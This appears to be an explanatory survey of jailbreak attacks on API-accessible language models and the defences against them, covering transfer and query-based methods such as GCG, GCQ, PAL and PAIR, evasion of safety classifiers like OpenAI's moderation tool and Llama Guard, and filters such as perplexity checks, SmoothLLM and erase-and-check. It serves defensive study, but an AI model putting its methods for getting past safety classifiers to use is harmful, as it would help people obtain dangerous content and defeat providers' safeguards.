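# Defending API-accessible language models against transferred and query-based attacks

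## Transfer attacks, query-based attacks and the safeguards they meet

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most people who use the strongest models don't have a copy of one, and instead send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive text back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access this way. Customers have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal states. API access also lets the provider place checks between the customer and the model, to stop customers who want things the provider has decided not to supply, such as working malware or help with a biological weapon.

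Attackers get around those checks in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack on one model and replays it on another without using feedback from the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends many queries to the target and uses its responses to improve the next attempt. Some early defences were designed only for transfer attacks. Whether they also hold against query-based attacks depends largely on what the API reveals and how often the attacker can query it.

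### A request's path through an API

When someone sends a question to a commercial model, the provider first checks their account. Payment details may be enough, or the provider may require more. OpenAI, for example, treats verification as one part of eligibility, and some of its models and features also need separate approval.

The text then goes to an input classifier, which is a type of safety classifier. Safety classifiers are separate models or probes (small detectors that read the main model's internal activity) that decide whether a request or an answer is harmful and whether to block it. If the request isn't blocked, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to turn down harmful requests. This training doesn't always teach the model to refuse outright. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", answers that stay within safe limits while still being of some use,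 and found that this made the model both safer and more helpful than refusal training did.

An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers have been able to stop a streamed answer part-way since the Claude 4 models. OpenAI can also hold back the stream from a user who may be breaking its rules while it runs further checks. If the request fails them, the user sees no text.

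Real systems are less orderly than this sequence. *Risky Business*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the safeguards around OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Besides refusal training, they include automated monitoring that first flags conversations about biology and then checks whether the answers are allowed. Human experts also watch for violations and can have accounts suspended, though their review may well come after the answer has gone out.

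Users see little of how these safeguards work. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when one of the company's classifiers declines a request, the user receives an ordinary response with a refusal marker. The response usually includes a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and contains either no text or an answer that breaks off. Customers can arrange for another model to answer instead, and the response then shows which model answered. OpenAI may return a specific error code for a suspicious cybersecurity request, sometimes partway through a streamed response.

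The provider sees far more: the full text, the classifiers' results, the account and, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement, whatever that account has sent before. For customers with such agreements, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests. A stateless classifier judges each query or conversation on its own. A stateful monitor also considers earlier queries, possibly from other accounts, an approach researchers first tried on image classifiers.

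### Exact strings, general compliance and the image precedent

The attacker's goal matters as much as the route. The goal may be a harmful string, which is an exact text that the model must output character for character, or a harmful behaviour, which is compliance with a harmful request in any wording. The distinction has practical consequences when the model is connected to other software. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, give the example of a malicious command to a plugin, which works only if the wording is right, and point to models that can make payments or send emails for their users.

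In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack on a surrogate model, which they control and use in place of the target. In 2023, strings prepared on freely available models got several commercial models to comply with harmful requests. Hayase and colleagues write that transfer alone cannot make a model output an exact string, a difficulty they trace back to research on images.

That research concerns adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that people hardly notice, yet enough to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested 100 photographs on five neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. They altered each photograph to fool one network, then gave it to the other four. When any wrong label counted as success, each of the other networks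 mislabeled between 61% and 95% of the altered photographs. When the attack aimed for a label chosen in advance, it succeeded every time on the original network but on only 0% to 4% of photographs on the others.

Part of the explanation is geometric. The same researchers moved one photograph away from its original along two directions and mapped the label each network gave at every point. The regions where the networks were right had closely matching boundaries, so a change that moved the image out of one network's region usually moved it out of the others' too. Further out, the wrong labels differed from network to network. No map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most labels an attacker might choose did not appear on it. One photograph is weak evidence for a general account, but the maps fit the success rates well.

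Targeted transfer is difficult but possible. When Liu and colleagues prepared each picture against four networks at once, the fifth network gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) later achieved targeted transfer between models with no categories in common.

An attacker who can query the target does not need an attack that transfers from another network. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that the target's final label is enough. Its Boundary Attack began with a picture that already had the wanted label and moved it gradually towards a different picture, keeping only changes that preserved the label. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, people could plainly see a cat, but the model still labelled the picture a dalmatian. Making the alteration as small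 as possible took many more queries. In a test where any wrong label counted, the attack averaged 1.2 million queries, while an efficient method with access to the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input most affect the output) needed a few dozen passes through the network. By 2024, according to Hayase and colleagues, the best query-based attacks could make ImageNet classifiers output a chosen label nearly 100% of the time with a few thousand queries.

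Brendel and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed strong because it deprived attackers of usable gradients. A standard gradient attack failed against it, but the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded. The alterations it needed were about as small as those for undefended networks on handwritten digits, and somewhat larger on small colour photographs. The researchers also noted that networks trained on adversarial examples transferred from other models had withstood nearly every attack in a 2017 competition. That result covered replayed attacks, so it doesn't establish how well such networks would resist an attacker who can query them.

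The parallel with language models is loose but useful. Getting a model to comply in any words is like causing any wrong label, and getting it to produce an exact string is like causing a chosen label, except that there are vastly more possible strings than the 1,000 image categories. Text also changes in whole tokens, while a pixel can change very slightly, so the query counts from image attacks do not carry over to language models.

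### Feedback, from scores to a single bit

Feedback is whatever a response reveals to the attacker, and the most informative kind is a score. Some APIs have returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens. With these, an attacker can measure whether a change to the prompt made the text they want slightly more likely, even when the model still refuses. Safety classifiers can return scores as well. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes configurable filters that rate an answer for the probability and severity of harm. The documentation mentions rounding to one decimal place, though its sample responses show eight. OpenAI's moderation tool gives a value between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Both are meant to let developers set their own rules. Their scores help an attacker only if the classifier that blocks content is the same one or behaves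 much like it.

Text is the next most useful feedback for an attacker after numerical scores, because two refusals can't be ranked as finely as two numbers. A refusal may be curt or apologetic, or may include part of what the attacker asked for, and a person or another language model can use these differences to revise the prompt.

The least informative feedback an attacker can get is a single bit, allow or block. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that attackers facing a separate classifier usually get only this bit, and that most earlier automated methods fail under this condition. Commercial refusals often reveal slightly more, because a policy category or the point where an answer breaks off helps narrow down what triggered the classifier.

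In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much harder an attack becomes with each loss of information. They attacked one ImageNet classifier, always aiming for a randomly chosen label, and varied only what the attacker could see.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
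| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Taking away the scores barely lowered the success rate but multiplied the queries by more than 200, because the attacker had to build a rough substitute for a score out of many yes-or-no answers. The last row covers 100 pictures, and the others cover 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues quote a commercial image API that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the cost of the median attack rises from under $30 to about $6,500, which is an obstacle for some attackers but not all.

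The label-only figure is also out of date. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) addressed budgets below 1,000 queries, and *ADBA* (2024) reports high success with few queries against six modern networks. Inkawhich and colleagues found that starting a query-based attack from a transferred example reduces the number of queries it needs. An attacker can therefore combine the two methods, and a defender cannot assume they will be used separately.

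### Counting the tries

Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of harmful attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

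Independence is a strong assumption. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending that text again gains nothing. The 0.1% may also be concentrated in a few unusual topics that the filter never catches, so an attacker interested in something else would keep failing. In both cases the formula overstates the danger.

An estimate of an attacker's chances that ignores feedback can badly understate them. Someone opening a lock with four wheels of ten digits faces up to 10,000 combinations if they learn only whether the lock has opened. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are more than enough, because they can solve each wheel separately. Scores give an attacker this kind of feedback on partial progress. A bare allow-or-block bit often gives none, since every early attempt is blocked and the attacker can't tell which ones came close.

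The formula changes accordingly. If attempt *t* has its own chance *pₜ* of success, given that all earlier attempts failed, the overall chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In an invented example, one attacker makes independent tries, each with a 0.1% chance of success (*p*), while another starts at the same *p* but learns enough to double it after every 100 queries. After 500 queries, the independent attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success, and the learning attacker about 96%. A filter that misses a tenth as many attacks forces the independent attacker to make about ten times as many attempts, but it delays the learning attacker by only 300 or 400 queries.

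The usual measures of an attack need a query budget, the number of queries an attacker may use in a test. The attack success rate is the share of harmful targets for which an attack succeeds within that budget. Ilyas and colleagues allowed their score-based attack up to a million queries and reported a success rate of 99.2%. The median number of queries was 11,550, so a limit set there would have given the same attack on the same classifier a success rate of about 50%. Scoring can also reflect repeated attempts. AISI reports both an average score and the best of 50 tries at each question, and the second figure makes the attack look considerably more effective.

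The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that a defence blocks. It should be reported alongside the attack success rate because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. Suppose one filter misses 0.1% of attacks and blocks 0.1% of harmless queries, while a stricter one misses 0.01% and blocks 1%. Against ten independent attempts, the stricter filter lowers the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, and a provider might reasonably decide that this doesn't justify wrongly blocking ten times as many customers. At 1,000 attempts, it lowers the chance from 63% to 10%, which seems easier to justify. At 10,000, it lowers the chance from near certainty to 63%, so neither filter is good enough.

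A business that sends 1,000 harmless queries through the more lenient filter also has the same 63% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent, so a provider that closed accounts at the first block would soon lose its busiest customers. Anthropic is similarly cautious about billing for refusals. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, it charges for some requests that it refuses before any output, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories included biology but not cybersecurity.

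## 2023: filters built against transferred strings

The strings that got several commercial models to comply in 2023 came from a single project, described by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched for suffixes, short runs of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. They used Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, as surrogates. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs the surrogates' gradients to find tokens that make compliance more likely. They tuned each suffix on 25 harmful behaviours, then tested it unchanged on commercial models with 388 other harmful behaviours.

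| Target model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column gives success rates with up to four tries per behaviour. For PaLM 2, the model behind Google's Bard chatbot, the researchers also drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any complied, so its rates are slightly inflated.

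GPT-4 and Claude Instant complied about equally often, while Claude 2 almost never did. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. On Claude Instant, suffixes tuned on Vicuna alone worked for at most 2.6% of behaviours, while one tuned on both Vicuna and Guanaco worked for 37.6%. The researchers suspect that transfer to OpenAI's models was easier because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. These figures are now out of date, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic saw preliminary results before publication and newer models have replaced all five models.

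The same experiments gave some evidence that feedback from the target would help an attacker. As the search went on, the suffixes kept getting better at attacking the surrogates, but their success on other models rose and then fell, probably because they had begun to overfit to the surrogates. An attacker who never queries the target can't tell when to stop the search. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording by hand each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

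### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes look like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, and the simplest defence measures how improbable such text is. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2, a small and old language model. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where each *p* is the probability GPT-2 gives to a token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 1,000 equally likely ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and all the relevant ones scored above 200.

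Some harmless prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas compared about 175,000 ordinary prompts and found high perplexity in short phrases, program code, mathematics and languages other than English. GCG prompts, however, are long because they contain a full request plus a suffix. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like normal text.

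Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in the benchmark, so it blocks only unusual text, whether or not the content is harmful. On five open models, at most 1% of the attacked prompts passed. A windowed version, which scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk exceeds the threshold, let none through. However, the plain filter also blocked about 6% of harmless instructions on average, and the windowed one about 9%, which Jain and colleagues considered far too many for a filter used alone.

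They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and optimized the suffixes for low perplexity as well as compliance. The resulting suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. When the search gave more weight to fluency, the attack did no better than the bare request. Shorter suffixes did best, and at one length 52% worked on the model and 32% passed the filter. An image attack would normally have met both goals at once. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to the weakness of existing search methods for text and said that better ones might appear.

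### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

A provider can also change the input before it reaches the model. Jain and colleagues tested a paraphrasing defence in which GPT-3.5 rewrote each prompt and the target model answered the rewritten version. The paraphrase is meant to keep the request but lose the exact tokens of the suffix.

On Vicuna, the suffixes had raised compliance from 5% to 79%, and paraphrasing brought it back to 5%. On Guanaco, the corresponding figures were 31%, 96% and 33%. Alpaca, another open model, complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, and paraphrasing left it at 88%. So the defence removed the suffix's effect, but a model that would have answered the plain request usually still answered it. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by roughly 10% to 15%.

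The paraphraser is itself a model, and an attacker who knows which model it is can try to control its output. With access to the weights of a Llama 2 paraphraser, researchers found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. This is one demonstration, and the attack would be harder if the weights were secret.

Retokenisation is a gentler defence that randomly breaks some tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but a suffix that depends on particular tokens may stop working. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also became slightly more willing to answer plain harmful requests, perhaps because it had learned to refuse only normally tokenised text. Jain and colleagues also tried strings designed to be unaffected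 by the splitting, which did no better than the originals on Vicuna and Guanaco. However, they prepared those strings without the defence in place, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can test each attempt against it.

### SmoothLLM and the vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that small changes to the characters in a GCG suffix can easily stop it working. Without a defence, the suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Some ways of changing a tenth of the characters in each suffix brought the success rate below 1%.

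SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each copy. It changes the whole prompt because the position of a suffix isn't known in advance. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer complies with a harmful request. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the majority.

Suppose each copy neutralises the attack with probability α, independently of the others. With *N* copies, the chance that the defence wins the vote is

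Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every *t* from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. Take five copies and α = 0.8:

- exactly three copies neutralise the attack: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.205
- exactly four: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.410
- all five: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328

The total is about 0.94, so voting turns an 80% defence into a 94% one.

For a fixed string, the copies do fail independently, because SmoothLLM draws each copy's changes separately and the attacker chose the string beforehand. The weak point is the 0.8, because it depends on the string and an average can hide large differences. If half the strings always fail and the other half fail on 60% of copies, the average is still 0.8, but a five-copy vote stops only 84% of attacks. An attacker without feedback doesn't know which strings fail less often, but one who can query the defended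 system can find them and try to improve them. If tuning lowers α to 0.4, five copies stop the attack only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for one copy, because a majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely.

Resubmitting a string unchanged also helps the attacker, because SmoothLLM makes new random changes and takes a new vote each time. In the example with α = 0.8, the string gets through 5.8% of the time, so 12 submissions give it about an even chance of getting through at least once. The randomness does help the provider by making the attacker's feedback noisy, so comparing two similar strings takes more queries.

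In published tests, SmoothLLM worked well against GCG, the attack that inspired it. With more than six copies and random character swaps, it kept GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to 14% on Vicuna. The benefit was smaller against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language and revises it after seeing the target's replies. PAIR's success rate fell by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, though by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The defence multiplies the number of model calls by the number of copies, and it makes answers worse. In one configuration, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original prompt if the vote indicates it is safe avoided the loss in quality on an instruction-following test.

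Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM doesn't provide usable ones, so they tuned suffixes on a simplified version of the defence and then tested them on the real one. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. But this was still a transfer attack, so it doesn't show how well SmoothLLM would resist an attacker who used its responses to improve the suffixes.

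SmoothLLM also has a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that an attack always fails once a fixed number of characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. On Vicuna and Llama 2, attack success declined gradually as they changed more characters and levelled off above zero. In one of their fitted curves, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes. They derived a weaker guarantee that allows for some attacks still working, but it depends on a success rate measured on existing attacks and assumes the attacker doesn't adapt the string to the altered copies.

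### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, wanted a defence that would hold against attacks nobody had seen yet. They pointed out that attacks under the name AutoDAN could already get past perplexity filters with natural-looking text. Their method, erase-and-check, relies on a safety classifier and on a limit *d*, the largest number of tokens it will remove:

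1. Run the classifier on the whole prompt, and block the prompt if the classifier flags it.
2. Remove the last token and run the classifier again, then remove the last two, and so on up to *d*.
3. Block the prompt if the classifier flags any of these shortened versions.

Suppose the classifier flags a harmful request *P*, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most *d* tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly *P*, so the defence must block the prompt. This guarantee holds for every suffix up to that length, so even ten million queries to the defended system would not help the attacker find one that works. Among the 2023 defences, this is the only one whose guarantee still holds when attackers can learn from the system's responses.

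The guarantee can't be better than the classifier. One version used Llama 2, which flagged 92% of 520 plain harmful requests. Another used DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, which flagged all 120 in its test. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version passed about 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 98%. The erasing is necessary because a GCG attack on the DistilBERT classifier alone reduced its detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens.

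Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't cover suffixes longer than *d* tokens, or harmful requests in words that the classifier misses even when nothing has been added. The defence also needs much more computation if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt. It makes at most *d* + 1 checks for a suffix, but for scattered tokens it must try every combination, which took 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT to cover six tokens. Kumar and colleagues also offered faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. One detected more than 90% of GCG attacks after checking 30% of the shortened prompts, but gave no guarantee.

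### Training on known attacks

The standard defense for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to resist them. An image attack may take only one gradient step, but a GCG string can take hours on several processors, so generating new strings throughout training was impractical. Jain and colleagues instead mixed ordinary instructions with harmful prompts that people had written for an earlier testing project, and trained the model to refuse the harmful ones.

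This hardly helped. With further training, Alpaca's compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but with GCG suffixes attached it only fell from 96% to 95%. A harsher version, which also trained the model away from the harmful answers, left it repeating the same word whatever the question. In this experiment, training on one kind of known attack did not carry over to another. Training on the GCG strings would presumably have blocked those strings, and Alon and Kamfonas thought that providers had probably already blocked the published example. But a new run of the search produces a new string, and resistance to the old one may not extend to it.

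### What the filters assume

All of these defences rely on a description of the attack string, and most also work only if the attacker does not learn from the defended system.

| Defence | Assumption about the string | Assumption about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Unnatural: at least part of it is improbable text | Does not look for fluent strings that pass |
| Paraphrasing | Fragile: rewording destroys it | Does not learn what survives the paraphraser |
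| Retokenisation | Fragile: it needs particular tokens | Does not test strings against the random splits |
| SmoothLLM | Fragile: a few changed characters break it | Does not select strings that survive the vote |
| Erase-and-check | Added: a recognisable request plus at most *d* tokens | None, as long as the string has this form |
| Adversarial training | Already known, or close to a known one | Does not search again after the training |

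The two kinds of assumption can fail separately. Someone who copies a fluent jailbreak from a web forum defeats a perplexity filter without any feedback. An attacker with unlimited feedback still gains nothing against erase-and-check if limited to short suffixes. Feedback matters mainly because it helps an attacker find strings that don't fit the filter's assumptions about what an attack looks like.

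### The case for cheap filters

Jain and colleagues presented their defences as baselines and argued that researchers should judge them by how much computation an attacker needs to get past them. The original GCG attack used 513,000 model evaluations, five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on images, so a filter that makes the search much harder could make the attack impractical for many people. They also thought it unrealistic to assume that attackers know every part of a commercial defence, and noted that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from keeping their models secret. A provider can paraphrase only the prompts a filter flags instead of rejecting them, which spares most customers the loss of quality that paraphrasing causes. It can also use the flags to look for malicious accounts.

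There is a good case for using perplexity filters against copied attacks. Once somebody has published a working string, anyone can reuse it without further work, and a filter needs only one pass through a small model to stop it. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), the filters also made low perplexity a de facto requirement for new attacks. Hayase and colleagues argued that defences which only break transfer would not be effective, but conceded that a perplexity filter would catch their own query-based attack unless it was modified.

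Robey and colleagues compared the roughly 256,000 queries GCG needs for one suffix with the 20 or fewer that SmoothLLM needs for one prompt. The comparison is less favourable to the defence when a suffix can be reused, because the attacker runs GCG once, on a surrogate, while the provider runs SmoothLLM on every prompt, including harmless ones. At 20 copies each, the provider has made 256,000 model calls after 12,800 prompts. Estimates of false positives also differ. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a wide-ranging review, describes perplexity filters as appealing because they rarely block legitimate users, which is hard to reconcile with the 6% to 9% false positive rate that Jain and colleagues measured. The review also reports the sceptics' view that a sufficiently resourceful attacker should in principle be able to get around such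 added layers, and calls for testing them with adaptive attacks.

### Later tests of the same filters

Researchers have since run such tests, and the results vary by defence. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) compares several defences against ordinary PAIR and a version adapted to each defence. The perplexity filter stopped GCG almost completely but did very little against PAIR. The adaptive version succeeded against the filter between 12% and 98% of the time, depending on the test. These results fit the filter's assumption that attacks contain improbable strings, since PAIR writes ordinary sentences.

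Erase-and-check did much better, and adaptive PAIR succeeded against it only 2% to 12% of the time. Its guarantee doesn't explain this, because PAIR rewrites the whole request instead of only adding a suffix. A more likely reason is that the defence blocks a prompt if any one of many shortened versions looks harmful, which makes it strict in general. In the same tests, it made the model significantly less helpful. Kumar and colleagues' Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts, but ChatGPT had generated those prompts, and real customers' requests may be harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

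Attackers can sometimes get past these filters without adapting to them. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) replayed 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six current open models with and without the filters. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 13.2% with erase-and-check and 11.5% with perplexity filtering. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any filter, so the model's own training made far more difference than the choice of defence.

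Pratap and colleagues also concluded that a defence can make a model less safe, because SmoothLLM raised compliance from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4. They suggest that the random typing errors weakened the model's tendency to refuse. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Compliance on Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts, so some of the differences must be noise between runs. The finding that the filters gave little protection against fluent text is better supported, since it appears across the models and agrees with what Alon and Kamfonas reported about hand-written jailbreaks in 2023.

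Replacing random typing errors with rewording doesn't solve the problem either. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed voting over the model's responses to reworded copies of the prompt, partly because changing characters gave only moderate protection against PAIR and made ordinary answers worse. In the 2026 tests by Pratap and colleagues, the average attack success rate against this version was 16%, slightly higher than with no defence. A faithful paraphrase preserves a harmful request that is in the meaning of the text. Attackers who adapt to the defence have succeeded more often, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of 12 recent defences.

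## 2024: attacks that query the target model, and the removal of scores from APIs

GCG needs the gradients of the model it attacks, so in 2023 attackers could use it against a commercial model only by transfer. Hayase and colleagues noticed that only the first of GCG's two steps depends on gradients. In each round, GCG uses gradients to shortlist small changes to the attack text, then runs the model on each changed version and keeps the one that makes the wanted output most probable. An attacker can do the second step through an API that returns log-probabilities, and can use a surrogate model for the first. The surrogate only reduces the number of queries, because the attacker uses the target's own scores to choose which change to keep. Hayase and colleagues called this attack Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ).

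### Exact strings from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct

In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with 574 harmful strings and a limit of $1 per string, GCQ made the model output 79.6% of the strings for 10 cents or less each and 86.0% for 20 cents or less. The whole experiment cost $80. The surrogate was Mistral 7B, a small open model with no safety training. It has no refusals for an attack to overcome, so it would have been a poor choice for a transfer attack, but it was good enough for generating candidate changes to the prompt.

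For comparison, they replayed GCG strings between open models without querying the target. This produced none of the wanted strings in any of the four pairings they list. With the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as surrogate and the 7-billion-parameter version as target, GCQ succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 0% for replaying. Because both tests used the same two models, this is the clearest evidence in the paper that feedback from the target made the difference. However, the open-model tests allowed nearly 400 times as many queries per string as the GPT-3.5 test.

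Part of GCQ's success on GPT-3.5 came from the starting prompt, which produced 161 of the strings (28%) before any search. GCQ found about 72% of the remaining strings for up to 10 cents and 81% for up to 20 cents. The starting prompt also helped the search. When Hayase and colleagues began from random text instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. Image attacks depend much less on where they start, and the researchers took this difference as a sign that text attacks were still fairly weak.

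Longer targets made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. With a 20-token attack text, the success rate was 97.9% for targets of up to 20 tokens but dropped sharply for longer ones. Hayase and colleagues then reran the attack on the 39 longer targets that had failed, using a longer attack text and a limit of $2 per target. All 39 succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents.

Some solutions were also unreliable. OpenAI's model gave slightly different scores to identical queries, and when the researchers tried each solution once more, 519 of them (about 90%) produced the string again. This is a small inconvenience for an attacker, who can resend a failed prompt. The target's age is a more serious limitation. OpenAI's *gpt 3.5 turbo instruct* page describes a model with roughly the abilities of the GPT-3 era, available only through a legacy part of the API, so the success rates don't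 carry over to current chat models. As the previous section noted, a perplexity filter would also have caught these attack texts unless the attacker modified them.

### OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard

The same method works against a safety classifier that returns scores. Hayase and colleagues attacked the version of OpenAI's moderation tool that the company then called its most robust. They added a suffix to each harmful string and tried to lower the sum of the tool's harm scores until it no longer flagged the text. The attack used no surrogate. The tool was free, so the only burden was the number of requests, each of which could hold 32 texts.

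When each string had its own suffix, ten requests (320 scored texts) were enough to get 91.4% of strings past the tool with a 20-token suffix and 83.8% with a 5-token suffix. The researchers also looked for a single suffix that would work on any string, tuning it on 20 strings and testing it on the other 554. A 20-token suffix got 99.2% of those 554 past the tool after 2,000 requests, and a 5-token suffix got 94.8% past it after 40,000.

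The tool had missed 34% of the strings to begin with, which inflates the figures, especially the lower ones. If the 91.4% includes those strings, the suffixes worked on about 87% of those the tool would otherwise have flagged. The correction hardly changes the result for the universal suffix.

Llama Guard, Meta's openly released safety classifier, took slightly more queries to evade than OpenAI's tool, though the gap narrowed as the search continued. After 320 queries, the attack had succeeded on 87% of strings with 20-token suffixes and 59% with 5-token ones. Both tests gave the classifier a finished text. In a real system, an attacker trying to get an answer past an output classifier would also have to make the main model write the suffix, which is harder.

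### Attacks that seek compliance

GCQ seeks harmful strings. Most query-based attacks from the same period seek harmful behaviours, and several get by with much less feedback.

The attack most similar to GCQ is *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), which was developed at about the same time. It also uses a surrogate to choose candidates and the target's log-probabilities to rank them. An optional step retrains the surrogate on the target's answers during the attack to make the two models behave more alike. PAL searches for a prompt that makes the target begin with a fixed, agreeable opening, in the hope that the rest of the answer will follow. That opening was only a rough guide to whether the attack had worked. On one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAL got harmful answers for 37 of 50 requests, but only 6 of those answers began with the exact words it was aiming for. The researchers counted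 an answer as a success only if they judged that it would help someone do harm.

The attack in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses no surrogate model. It combines a hand-written prompt with a random search, which makes small changes to a suffix and keeps those that raise the log-probability of an agreeable first word. Much of the attack's success came from the prompt. The prompt alone succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 28% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, where adding the search raised the success rate to 96%. The standard prompt failed on every request to GPT-4o, even with the search, but a version written for that model succeeded on 72% alone and 100% with the search.

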